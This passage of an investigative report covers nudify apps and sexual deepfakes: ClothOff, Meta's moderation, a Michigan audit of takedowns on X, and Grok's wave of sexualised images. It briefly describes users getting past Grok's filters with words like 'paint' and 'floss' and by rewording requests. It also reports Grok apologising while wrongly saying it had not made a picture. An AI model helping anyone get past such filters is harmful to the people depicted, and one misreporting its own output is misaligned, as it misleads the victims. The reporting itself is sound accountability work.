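ClothOff kept running after the boys were punished. Two months after the sentences, Fortune (2024) found the tool still easily accessible and advertised as able to undress any photo within seconds. CBS News reported that it had more than three million visits in a single month in late 2024.

The AEPD opened a separate investigation into the app itself on 28 February 2024, about five months after it opened the Almendralejo file. *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones*, the decision that closed the case, describes the investigation. On 8 March an inspector signed in through a Google account, uploaded a picture of a person and pressed a button marked "undress". The site returned a picture of the person naked. Its only visible precaution was a notice that users must be adults, must not use other people's photographs without permission and were solely responsible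 for what they made. The privacy policy did not name a company.

The agency spent the rest of the year finding out whom to write to. The public register of web addresses did not show who owned the site, so in April the agency asked its Estonian counterpart about a company there that might be connected. The Estonian agency found no link in public records and promised more information, which never arrived. In late November and early December 2024, companies involved in registering the address gave the agency the names of an organisation and a person.

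The agency wrote to both on 23 April 2025, 139 days after learning the person's name. The post office returned one letter because the address was incomplete, and the other was still listed as in transit when the agency wrote its decision. An email to the app's support desk bounced. That same day the inspectors found the original website dead and an identical service running at a new address. When they tested it again in late May, ClothOff charged some users and gave others a free picture of the person in a tiny bikini. It still had a mobile app and a Telegram bot.

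After looking for the business behind the pictures for nearly sixteen months, the agency closed the file without a penalty because it could not identify who was responsible. The decision is undated, but the last check it records took place on 20 June 2025, exactly a year after the boys were sentenced. By comparison, the Spanish authorities took nine months to identify and punish the fifteen teenagers.

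ClothOff's secrecy is only partly to blame for this. The agency took more than four months to write to a person whose name and address it had. It had also seen that ClothOff depended on identifiable companies, since users signed in through Google or X and the bot ran on Telegram. Yet the decision records no request to any of them to stop serving the app. A data protection agency may lack the power to demand that, but the search for an owner was only one way to stop the tool, and it depended on the owner's cooperation.

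People meanwhile used the app on new victims. In March 2026 David Calvo, a prosecutor in the southern Spanish province of Almería, told a conference that his office was investigating fake nudes of at least 18 pupils at one secondary school. He did not name the town. El Español's *La Fiscalía investiga imágenes de desnudos con IA de 18 menores* (2026) reports that the images were made with ClothOff. Europa Press' *La Fiscalía investiga el desnudo con el uso de la IA* adds Calvo's estimate that the tool produces some 3,900 nudes of women a day, without giving its basis. At that rate it would produce about 1.4 million a year, and a case like the one in Almendralejo would account for a tiny fraction of them.

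In the United States, the anonymous Westfield girl also went to court in October 2025, two years after the school found out about the pictures. She sued AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a company registered in the British Virgin Islands that she believes runs ClothOff, and two people in Belarus whom a Guardian investigation had linked to it. Vogt brought the case with a Yale Law School clinic, where students work on real cases under supervision. *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into ‘Hyperrealistic’ Porn* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that the suit alleges ClothOff lacked the safeguards needed to prevent sexual images of children. The suit also alleges that several other nudify apps run on ClothOff's technology. If so, shutting down one company could disable several products. Telegram is named as a nominal defendant only, because it hosted the bots, according to India Weekly.

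ClothOff replied through Fox News that it was "technically impossible" to make sexual images of children with its service. Sixteen months earlier, the Badajoz court had found that boys used it on girls as young as eleven. The company may have added a filter since, but that would not explain the Almería pictures.

In the suit, the plaintiff asks for the site to be taken off the internet and all its images deleted. New Jersey 101.5 reported that the family was still fighting the case in early 2026. Their lawyers were having trouble finding the people they had sued, according to TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake*. By then the two main app stores had dropped ClothOff and most social platforms had banned it, but it was still available on the web and through Telegram. People in Britain may no longer be able to open the site, according to Fox News' *Teen girl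 sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images*, but Americans still could after the suit began.

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued to shut down ClothOff and similar sites, and Indicator later counted two settlements and 11 websites closed in California. Legal action can therefore work against some nudify companies, probably those with more to lose from ignoring it. ClothOff has so far lost a web address and its place in the app stores.

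Microsoft changed Designer within five days of the Swift pictures spreading widely, but more than two years after the Almendralejo case, nobody had got ClothOff to change anything important. Fame doesn't explain this difference well, because ClothOff makes fake nudes of celebrities as readily as of schoolgirls, and no famous victim is known to have got it fixed either. The companies' businesses explain it better, since Microsoft could lose customers by making fake nudes and ClothOff's customers come only for them.

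### What the families changed for others

Francesca Mani's campaign has gone better than her own case. Soon after the boy's suspension, she and her mother began speaking publicly and asked school boards, New Jersey's legislature and Congress for specific rules on deepfakes. By December 2024, about 14 months after the incident, the Westfield district had added AI to its harassment policy. In 2025, New Jersey made it a crime to make or distribute AI-generated sexual images without consent. Mani attended the White House signing of the federal Take It Down Act that year, and *Time* had already named her one of the most influential people in AI. She is now campaigning for the DEFIANCE Act, a federal bill that would let victims sue the people who make such images.

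Al Adib gained influence in Spain in a similar way. The government consulted her on an expert panel while drafting a bill to protect children online. The version that reached parliament in March 2025 would create a specific offence of spreading realistic sexual deepfakes, punishable by one to two years in prison. Sánchez Benítez thinks the new offence is unnecessary because the Almendralejo judgment showed that existing offences were enough. He may be right about the boys, but neither the judgment nor the proposed offence would have helped the AEPD find ClothOff's owner.

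A rule against the tools themselves came only on 2 December 2026, when a European Union ban on AI systems that generate sexual content without consent took effect, according to *Qué hacer si te encuentras tu cara o la de un menor* (2023), a guide since updated by the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es. That was more than three years after the Almendralejo families complained, and there were so many scandals in between that the ban can hardly be credited to them alone.

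The times below start from 20 September 2023 for Almendralejo and 20 October 2023 for Westfield, the date Mani gave the Senate. For Aledo, the only measure is the eight and a half months that a victim's mother reported.

| Case | Takedown | Source fix | Sanction | Rule change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almendralejo | 274 days for copies on the boys' phones; none known for copies on websites | none by early 2026 | 274 days for 15 boys; about 2 years for one boy's fine; none for ClothOff | over 3 years for the EU ban, which has many causes |
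| Westfield | within days, according to the school; the families doubt it | none by early 2026 | a suspension of one or two days, by a mother's account; no charges; none for ClothOff | about 14 months at most for the school's policy |
| Aledo | 8½ months | none known | none mentioned at the hearing | the Take It Down Act, in 2025 |

### How ordinary are these cases?

The girls were not famous when the boys harmed them, but their cases have become among the best known of their kind. Manchado and Ejerique (2026), in *Qué pasó con Almendralejo, el primer gran caso 'deepfake'*, returned to Almendralejo three years later because it was the first big case of its type in Spain. Reporters from the New York Times and *60 Minutes* went to Westfield, and Berry had a Senate hearing.

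Most schools have had far less attention. CBS News found nearly 30 similar cases in American schools over 20 months. Europa Press' *De Badajoz al último caso en Logroño* (2026) traces the Spanish cases from Almendralejo to the northern city of Logroño, where police are investigating a 14-year-old over fake pictures of nine schoolmates. Maldita.es reports that the pictures drew almost 40,000 views before they came down. HuffPost's *Alumnos de un instituto de La Rioja difunden imágenes sexuales* reports that more than ten girls aged 14 to 16 were targeted in January 2026 in Haro, a nearby town of 12,000. The regional education department opened an inquiry, but prosecutors would not confirm that they had opened one.

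Another AEPD *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones*, which doesn't name the place, describes a complaint from February 2024 that pupils at a school had received a link to an explicit AI image of a girl in their year. The agency closed that file too. One closed file proves little, since an agency can drop a case for many reasons, but it does show that a complaint doesn't always lead to a fine.

The number of such girls must be far larger than the number of news stories. La Moncloa, the Spanish government's press service, published a report in February 2026 in which one young person in five said somebody had spread AI-made nudes of them on social networks while they were minors. UNICEF's rates are far lower, but they cover a single year rather than a whole childhood. Even if the true rate were a tenth of the Spanish figure, a typical secondary school would have several victims.

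Lesser-known victims probably wait even longer for sanctions than these girls did. The AEPD opened the Almendralejo file because of the news, and few families have a mother whose posts reach the national press or a senator who needs witnesses for a bill. For takedowns, however, the publicized cases may make the wait look longer than it usually is. Reporters and senators look for families whom a platform has failed, so a girl whose picture came down an hour after she reported it is unlikely to appear in the news or at a hearing like the one in Dallas.

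## Why do platforms act on some reports and ignore others?

Most victims have no newspaper or senator to press their case, so their pictures come down only if the platform's own reporting system works. Outsiders can see little of how platforms decide which reports to act on. The best evidence concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, because Meta answers questions from the Oversight Board, a body it set up to review its decisions about individual posts. The Board picks a few cases from users' appeals. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post but can reject its recommendations about the rules. For X, the best evidence is an experiment by University of Michigan researchers.

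### From a report to a removal

Suppose a friend of Nora, the invented fifteen-year-old, sees the fake nude of her on Instagram and reports it. Meta's software will already have checked the picture when the boy posted it. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the software may remove a post automatically if it rates a violation as nearly certain. If it rates a violation as less certain, it queues the post for a human reviewer.

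Meta ranks posts for review by how much harm they could do, how quickly people are sharing them and how likely they are to break its rules, rather than taking them in order of arrival. Before it did this, reviewers spent most of their time on whatever users reported, which was often harmless. Meta's software can now settle a report without a person seeing it.

A fake that forty classmates have seen should rank high for harm, if the software can identify it as a fake, but it will rank near the bottom for speed of sharing. A fake of Taylor Swift ranks high for both, even if the software can't identify her. Fast sharing does add to the harm, but ranking reports by it gives more visible fakes higher priority.

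A report can also expire. Meta told the Board in 2024 that its system may close a report if nobody reviews it within 48 hours and the software doesn't rate a violation as highly likely. Reports of child sexual abuse material are exempt. This exemption should protect Nora, but perhaps only if her friend picks the right category on the form. If her friend picks "nudity", the report might expire like any other. Her friend can appeal, but the appeal can expire too, and after that she can only try the Board.

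If a reviewer decides against the picture, Meta removes that post. To find copies, it uses matching banks, which store digital fingerprints, called hashes, of banned images. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains how they work. Reviewers pick out an image, software converts it into a hash, and the hash goes into a bank linked to a particular rule. The system then compares other pictures on the platform with the bank. Meta can set a bank to delete matches, cover them with a warning or ignore them, and to check only new uploads or older posts as well.

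Once a fake picture is in a bank whose matches are deleted, the victim no longer has to find and report every copy. But matching only works on pictures already in the bank, and anybody with a nudify app can make a new one in seconds.

### Two public figures and one matching bank

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) covers two fake images that went through this system with opposite results. One resembled a public figure from India and the other a public figure from the United States. The Board did not name either woman.

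The Indian woman's picture was on an Instagram account that posted only AI-made or altered images of Indian women. It showed her naked from behind, with her face visible, and its maker probably started from a beachwear photograph in the same post. A user reported it as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so the system closed it, then closed the user's appeal. The user went to the Board, and Meta decided that it had made a mistake and removed the post only when the Board took up the case. It later disabled the account.

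The American woman's picture was in a Facebook group for AI creations. It showed someone groping her, and the caption named her. Another user had already posted an identical image, which Meta's specialists had removed and added to a matching bank, so the software recognised the new copy and took it down. The poster appealed, and the system closed the appeal automatically too.

Meta told the Board that it treated the two images differently because it had relied on press reports as evidence that the American image was circulating, and had found no such reports about the Indian one. It put the Indian image in a bank only after the Board asked why it hadn't. Meta doesn't bank every sexual fake it removes, because an entry can cause many removals, and its internal teams generally have to approve each request.

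The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the press. Both images broke Meta's rule against sexualised fakes, but the American one was more explicit and also broke a rule against showing someone squeezing a woman's breast. The Indian image didn't break the nudity rule because it was not a close-up. The American image may therefore have been easier for software to classify. Both women were also public figures, so the comparison doesn't show how Meta treats private people. Still, Meta gave press coverage as its reason, which is better evidence of the press's effect than the difference between the two outcomes.

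The Indian woman's case also shows that being a public figure is not enough to get a report acted on. Meta needed media coverage of that image or similar ones, and had none. The Oversight Board worried most about victims with no public profile, who must either accept that the picture is spreading or search for and report every copy.

Worldwide fame does not guarantee that a human will review a report. In a 2025 case, the Oversight Board examined a Facebook post in which a fake Ronaldo Nazário, the retired Brazilian footballer, promoted a gambling-style game. People viewed the post more than 600,000 times and reported it more than 50 times. The report that led to the case never reached a human reviewer, and neither did the appeal. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough to fight celeb deepfake*, Meta did not let its ordinary reviewers enforce the rule against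 fake celebrity endorsements, and the Board thought Meta probably feared removing genuine ones.

Ronaldo's case involved fraud, so it is a weak guide to cases involving sexual images. But the difficulty was similar, because a reviewer could not tell from the video whether Ronaldo had agreed to it, even if the post was popular, heavily reported and fake.

### A woman who was not a public figure

The Oversight Board decided its next important case on sexual fakes on the basis of consent. *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, published on 23 June 2026, concerns an eight-second Instagram video from September 2025 in which a woman adjusts a tight dress and her underwear shows in a few frames. The next day Meta's software flagged the video as possibly harmful and likely to spread, but the video ranked too low for a person to review it. A few days later two users reported it and one of them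 then appealed, but nobody reviewed the reports or the appeal.

The user who appealed told the Board that the video was a fake showing a friend. The friend had closed her account, but the person who posted the video kept making sexual content with her image. Meta's specialists reviewed the video only after the Board raised the case, and they left it up but restricted it to adults.

Meta said it had no sign that the woman was real, since she hadn't reported the video. If she had, it would have taken the video down. Her clothing counted as near-nudity only under Meta's rule on non-consensual intimate imagery, and that rule applies only when there is a sign that the person did not consent. Meta accepts these signs:

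- a vengeful context, such as a hostile caption or comment;
- an independent source, such as police records, press reports or a representative of the victim;
- a report from the person in the picture, or from someone with the same name.

Meta told the Board that it applies the same signs to public figures and everyone else. In practice, most of these signs don't help a private person. The person who posts the video writes the caption and can keep it bland. To get a police record, the victim has to make a separate complaint and hope that officers pursue it. Reporters are unlikely to write about her. A victims' organisation could vouch for her, but the Board doubted that this would help many people facing such abuse for the first time.

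The woman's remaining option was to report the video herself, but she had to know it existed, and she no longer had an account she could use to watch for it. Meta had a form for reporting intimate images, but at the time of the decision only residents of Texas and Florida could use it. Under Meta's rule, a report counted as a sign of non-consent if the reporter's name matched hers, so a report from a friend with a different name did not count.

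The Board overruled Meta, which promised to comply within seven days. The takedown took about nine months from the first reports, slightly longer than the wait in Aledo. But this video was much milder than a fake nude, which may be why the software ranked it low. The Board also relied on a friend's word that the woman was real and had not agreed. Meta reasonably objected that it couldn't know this, but its own rules kept the person most likely to know, other than the woman herself, from telling the company.

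The Board recommended that Meta treat evidence that a post is an AI-made sexual impersonation of a real person as a sign of non-consent. It also recommended letting users name trusted friends or relatives who could report such images for them, and adding a separate category for these fakes to reporting forms worldwide. Some members wanted to go further and let any account holder report on behalf of someone they recognised who had no account. The Board considered automatic face matching but rejected it over privacy, surveillance and bias concerns.

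Three months later, Meta had committed to none of this. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), updated on 22 September, listed all three recommendations as "assessing feasibility". Meta did not think the new sign of non-consent was workable, because people sometimes willingly share AI images of themselves. It also said it could not reliably verify, across so many users, that a friend was authorised to report. The Board had made a broader version of the consent recommendation in 2024. Meta responded in October 2025 by adding AI images to its rule on intimate imagery, but it still required separate evidence that the person had not consented.

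Meta pointed to another route that needs neither press coverage nor a friend. An adult can use StopNCII.org to make a hash of an intimate picture, real or fake, and participating platforms will look for matches. Take It Down, a service that shares its name with the American law, does this for minors. An unknown woman can therefore get her picture matched automatically, much as the famous American's was, but she has to know about the fake first and have a copy of it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* that people can evade this kind of matching by editing the picture and uploading it again.

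### Fifty fake nudes on X

Li and the rest of the Michigan team mainly tested whether the grounds for a victim's report affect how fast X removes a nude picture of her. Unlike Meta, X allows adult nudity if the people shown have consented, so a reviewer can't remove a picture just because it contains nudity. A victim can report that she didn't consent, which is a matter of X's own policy, or that the picture infringes her copyright, which is a matter of federal law.

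The researchers used AI to create five pictures of women who do not exist. The women were all white, looked between their mid-twenties and mid-thirties, and were shown nude from the waist up with their faces visible. The researchers then opened ten X accounts with no biography or profile picture. Each account posted all five pictures over two days, for a total of 50 posts. Every post had the same three pornographic hashtags and no other text.

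Five other accounts, one for each invented woman, reported the posts. For half of the posts, the supposed victim wrote that the picture showed her and that she did not consent to it. For the other half, she wrote that she owned the copyright and did not consent. The researchers kept the two messages as similar as they could, but they added extra legal wording to the copyright complaint because a trial run had shown that X wouldn't act on a short one. They reported each post separately and watched for 21 days.

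X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average and about 13 at the fastest. It removed none of the 25 pictures in the other group. X also temporarily suspended the five accounts that posted the copyright group's pictures, but did not contact the other five accounts. Yet its policy said that anyone who originally posts intimate pictures without consent would be immediately and permanently suspended.

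Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly once they receive a valid notice, and X could lose money by ignoring one. At the time, no federal law required platforms to remove a nude because the person in it objected, and another law, known as Section 230, shielded them from responsibility for most of what users post.

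The pictures reported under copyright came down about as quickly as the main Swift post, although pictures in the audit averaged only eight views. They showed nobody famous, no journalist asked about them, and no senator's staff called the platform, as a senator's staff had for the Aledo family. Legal exposure can therefore get a quick takedown for someone unknown. Other things can too, since X removed the Swift post without any reported copyright claim.

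In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), an article from the University of Michigan, Li draws a stronger conclusion: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." That is too broad for an experiment with 50 posts on one platform. X also removed all the pictures of the same woman reported for copyright within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals are more like five independent decisions. Even so, X removed every picture reported for copyright and none of the others, and chance is a poor explanation for that.

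The small audience is a bigger limitation. The study used new accounts with about 34 followers each, so it can't show what X would have done with a picture that was spreading. If X ranks reports as Meta does, these reports would have been near the bottom. But the pictures in the copyright group had equally few views, so low visibility alone can't explain why X ignored the other reports.

The two forms also had different requirements. The form for non-consensual nudity required official identification, which an invented woman doesn't have, while the copyright form required a street address, a link to the original picture and a legal declaration. If X was waiting for valid identification, some of its inaction was due to the missing ID rather than indifference. A real victim would still have a harder task, since she would have to send her ID to a website that was showing a nude of her.

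The researchers also tested only pictures of young white women, and only under American law. They ran the tests in 2024, before the law required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, so their results don't show how X handles the same reports now.

Copyright complaints are a poor option for most real victims. The photographer usually owns the copyright to a photograph, so a woman may have a claim to a selfie but not to a picture that a friend took of her. X also passes the name, email address and street address in a complaint to the person who posted the picture, which could be dangerous if he is a former partner or a stalker. 404 Media's *Twitter Acts Fast on Nonconsensual Nudity If It Thinks It’s a Copyright* reports the researchers' warning that many victims can't afford services that file such claims. X did not respond to the site's questions about the audit.

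The experiment raised ethical problems because the researchers put fake nudes on a public site and sent false reports to a company that had not agreed to take part. Their university's review board classed the study as "not regulated" because it technically involved no human subjects, which the researchers took as a sign that such boards are a limited guide to ethics. They ran each face through facial-recognition software and reverse image searches to check that it didn't match a real person. They didn't promote the posts, and chose X over Reddit because volunteers on Reddit would have had to look at the pictures.

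The study was still open to some objections. The AI model was probably trained on sexual images of women who never agreed to that use. The study also made work for X's staff, though its 25 copyright notices were only about 0.017% of the more than 150,000 that the company receives in a year. Testing the system with pictures of real victims would have been much worse.

### Why platforms hesitate

The audit also contains a good argument for the platforms. X took down 25 pictures and suspended five accounts based on reports from five women who did not exist. The pictures were fake nudes, so removing them did little harm. But someone with a grudge could make the same kind of false report against an adult performer who posts her own pictures, or against a critic. Li told Hindi that a law requiring fast removals could cause this kind of collateral damage.

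Meta has the same worry about false claims from third parties, and the risk is greater with a matching bank, where one mistake can remove many posts. In the Colombian case, a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence to the bank. In January 2022, the system deleted a copy that a user had posted 16 months earlier and that only three people had seen. Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Oversight Board brought up the case.

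Meta has since described ways to catch such errors, including a "hygiene sweep" that looks for patterns in appeals (Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon Depicting*). This history makes Meta's caution about banking understandable, but most victims will never have the press coverage that Meta relied on in the American case.

Reviewers also have to work out whether the person in a picture is real. AI can produce a convincing woman who resembles nobody, as it did in the Michigan pictures. Even if she is real, the picture doesn't show whether she consented. In 2024 the Oversight Board decided against presuming that all intimate images are non-consensual, because Meta would have removed too many legitimate ones and its automated tools couldn't have applied the rule. But in 2026 the Board held that AI-made sexual impersonations of real people are non-consensual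 by default. It accepted that Meta would sometimes remove a picture wrongly, but thought the harm to victims was serious enough to justify this.

The amount of material makes this harder. In its review of how Meta treats its most powerful users, the Oversight Board reported that the company was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules. Even at 99% accuracy, it would make a million mistakes a day, more than any company could have specialists look at individually.

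These arguments justify only some of what happened. Doubt about consent is a reason to leave a picture up after someone has looked at it and can't decide, but not to close a report that nobody has read, as Meta did in the Indian case. The account in that case openly advertised that its images were AI-made, and when the Board asked about the picture, Meta agreed at once that it broke its rules. The size of the queue is a better excuse for closing reports unread, though a company can choose how many people it hires and which reports it exempts from automatic closing. Meta could extend the exemption for child sexual abuse material to reports of intimate images. The Board considered asking for this in 2024 but felt it didn't know enough about the wider system to recommend it.

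The excuse may also be getting weaker. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta would rely less on outside reviewers and more on advanced AI. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, the newer models make fewer mistakes and will free people to make the most sensitive decisions. If so, Meta could use software to review every report of a fake nude instead of letting some expire. Someone would still have to tell the software that the woman is real and did not consent, and Meta's current rules don't let her friends do that for her.

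## What happened when one tool harmed famous and ordinary people at once?

The companies behind the Swift and Almendralejo images were so different that it is hard to tell how much fame mattered. With Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, the company was the same for every victim. xAI belongs to the same corporate group as X, where Grok has its own account. In 2025 and 2026, Grok produced sexual images of pop stars, politicians, unknown women and children. xAI left the fault at least partly in place after a reporter showed that Grok would undress Taylor Swift. It restricted the tool five months later, when users were undressing strangers in huge numbers and regulators were threatening action.

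### Taylor Swift in August 2025

On 4 August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, which makes pictures from written descriptions and turns them into short videos in one of four styles, including "spicy". Jess Weatherbed described her first attempt in The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025). She asked for Swift celebrating at the Coachella music festival, picked one of more than 30 pictures, chose "spicy" and confirmed her year of birth. Although she hadn't asked for nudity, the video showed Swift tearing off her clothes and dancing in a thong. When Weatherbed did ask for nude pictures, she got blank squares. xAI therefore had a filter on written requests, but the video setting bypassed it.

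She told BBC News' *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos* that The Verge had chosen Swift because of the January 2024 fakes. Her team assumed that if xAI protected any celebrity, Swift would be "first on the list". Gizmodo got Grok to make similar videos of other famous women, though it blurred or withheld some. The BBC could not verify the results itself.

X did not comment at first, and Musk spent the day encouraging people to share what they had made, according to Ars Technica's *Grok generates fake Taylor Swift nudes without being asked* (2025). Two days after The Verge's report, xAI made the tool free for everyone. The Consumer Federation of America and 14 other groups then sent a letter, *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), which describes a test on 11 August. Grok didn't offer "spicy" for real photographs that users uploaded,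 but it made nude videos from pictures it had generated, and those pictures could resemble real people. The letter doesn't say whether anyone tried to generate videos of Swift again. Even if xAI had blocked her name, Grok could still make nude videos that resembled real people.

For a while, celebrities were more exposed than other people. Like Designer, Grok could draw Swift from a text prompt alone, but not a stranger, and "spicy" did not work on uploaded photographs. In a letter sent on 14 August to the Federal Trade Commission, federal prosecutors and state attorneys general, the groups warned that xAI could drop the limit on uploads at any moment and "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". It is unclear what the Commission did with the letter. The deepfakes the groups had warned about came in large numbers four and a half months later.

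### From the edit button to the January limits

Since the spring of 2025, X users had been able to ask the Grok account to edit a picture, and Grok would post the result as a public reply. In late December, xAI also added an edit button to pictures on X, including other people's. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) dates the button to 23 or 24 December, while The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* gives 29 December. Users got past the filters with innocent words such as "paint" and "floss".

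The companies told the Canadian commissioner that they learned of the problem on 28 December, which fits the earlier date better. That day the Grok account apologised for a sexualised picture of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. The companies say they began searching for such posts at once. But on 31 December Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted 4.4 million images from the account in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

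*Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect people. On 8 January (9 January in some reports), xAI limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. It told the Canadian commissioner that it also began blocking requests to that account for sexualised images of identifiable people.

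The paywall made some sense because subscribers have a credit card on file, which in theory makes them easier to identify (Fortune, 2026). But it also meant that xAI was charging for a feature that its victims wanted stopped. Anyone could still make pictures for free in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later the company announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers (Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026)). PBS reported that the company also promised to block such images in places where the law forbids them. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok.

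The first limit came 11 days after 28 December, and the second came 17 days after that date. Both were source fixes, though incomplete, and applied regardless of who was in the picture.

### How many images, and of whom

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. This implies a total of about 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Because the second estimate is based on only 101 images, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

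The bigger uncertainty is what kind of pictures CCDH counted. It included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's joke bikini picture would qualify. It didn't examine the requests or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell which images were edits of real people, whether the originals were already revealing, or whether the people shown had consented.

Conger and colleagues used a different method. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through one AI model to detect women and another to classify the pictures as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. That is close to CCDH's figure for women alone, which The Independent reports as almost two million.

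The New York Times also couldn't determine how many of the 1.8 million Grok images it reported showed real women who had not consented. If only one in ten did, Grok would still have published 180,000 such images in nine days, compared with the 43,000 videos MrDeepFakes hosted at its peak.

Grok's images showed both famous and ordinary people. CCDH recognised Swift, the singer Selena Gomez, the former US vice president Kamala Harris and the Swedish deputy prime minister Ebba Busch, and also found a schoolgirl's selfie that Grok had altered to put her in a bikini. Conger and colleagues saw influencers, musicians and actresses alongside women who seemed to be everyday users of X. Neither team reported what share of the victims was famous.

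AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that around half of a sample of about 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%. Most of that fall must have come before the second limit could have had much effect, so the measures of 8 January probably caused it. A paywall alone would more obviously reduce the number of pictures than the share that were sexual, so the drop in the share supports xAI's statement that it had also started blocking requests. However, paying users may just have asked for different things.

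The improvement was on X, where Grok's replies were public. AI Forensics found that people could still make far more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts, in the separate app and on the Grok website, where pictures stay private unless the user shares a link. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it extended its blocks to the app and website on 14 January. Eight days later, Conger and colleagues reported that both still let users generate sexual content in private.

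Public posting adds to the harm, which is a good reason to deal with X first. But public posts were also the ones that reporters could see and researchers could count, and the law covered them more clearly. Ofcom said that gaps in the British Online Safety Act prevented it from investigating how people made illegal images inside the separate service. Ofcom still persuaded xAI to restrict that service too, though later tests found that the restrictions did not always work.

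### Getting a picture removed

The limits did nothing about pictures already on X. On 2 January a South Carolina woman posted a photograph of herself fully clothed. The next day she discovered that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She had an X account but had not asked Grok for anything. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the suit she filed on 23 January under the name Jane Doe. According to the suit, X refused to remove the picture, and more than a hundred people viewed it during the three days it stayed up. When she complained to Grok, it apologised but said that it had not made the picture and could not edit images.

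Three days is much quicker than the eight and a half months in Aledo, but according to the suit, X refused her request, so the picture's disappearance is not evidence that the reporting system worked. CCDH found that other pictures stayed up too, with 29% of the images it rechecked still available on 15 January.

Famous victims could not rely on getting a takedown either. In June 2026 WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of well-known women, including the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, on Grok's website. The platforms removed the material soon afterwards, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The press got those pictures removed, and reporters probably looked for famous faces because they could recognise them, whereas they would have had no way to identify Jane Doe.

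X told the Canadian commissioner that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery after reports from users in Canada. That count includes only posts reported in one country, so it isn't directly comparable to the estimates of millions. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a count for its separate app and website.

### Suing xAI

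Most of the plaintiffs are ordinary people. Three people from Tennessee sued in March 2026 over sexualised versions of their real photographs, all made while they were minors. Their lawyer said the originals were school and family pictures, according to Ta Nea's *ΗΠΑ* (2026). Like Jane Doe, they want to represent a class of victims, which would help people who can't afford a lawyer or don't want to come forward. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that an abuse survivor has proposed another class action, alleging that xAI trained Grok on images of child sexual abuse.

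Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, alleges that users made sexualised images of her with Grok. Despite her prominence, xAI denies liability and argues that obviously fictitious AI material cannot breach anyone's right to privacy, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. If a court accepted that argument, xAI could use it equally well against a claim by an unknown woman.

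Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that fights online sexual abuse, and a victims' fund won a court order against xAI in March 2026 without any famous plaintiff. xAI's lawyers argued that nobody could guarantee that all abuse would be prevented and that the company should not pay for what malicious users did. The Amsterdam court nevertheless banned xAI and Grok from making or distributing sexual images of people in the Netherlands without their explicit permission, and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance (Liberal.gr's *Ολλανδία*). The order requires xAI to fix the problem at its source and only threatens a sanction, but it took about three months, and the victims did not have to sue individually.

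In July xAI sued a 67-year-old Grok user from South Carolina. It accuses him of uploading innocent photographs of adults and children between 8 December and 18 February and rewording his requests until Grok sexualised the images. Police had already arrested him, and he faces eight charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI wants damages, and wants him to cover its legal costs if his victims sue the company, according to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. As in Almendralejo, the authorities found it easier to pursue the person who made the images than the company that supplied the tool. The dates in xAI's complaint suggest that he kept getting around its safeguards for a month after the January limits.

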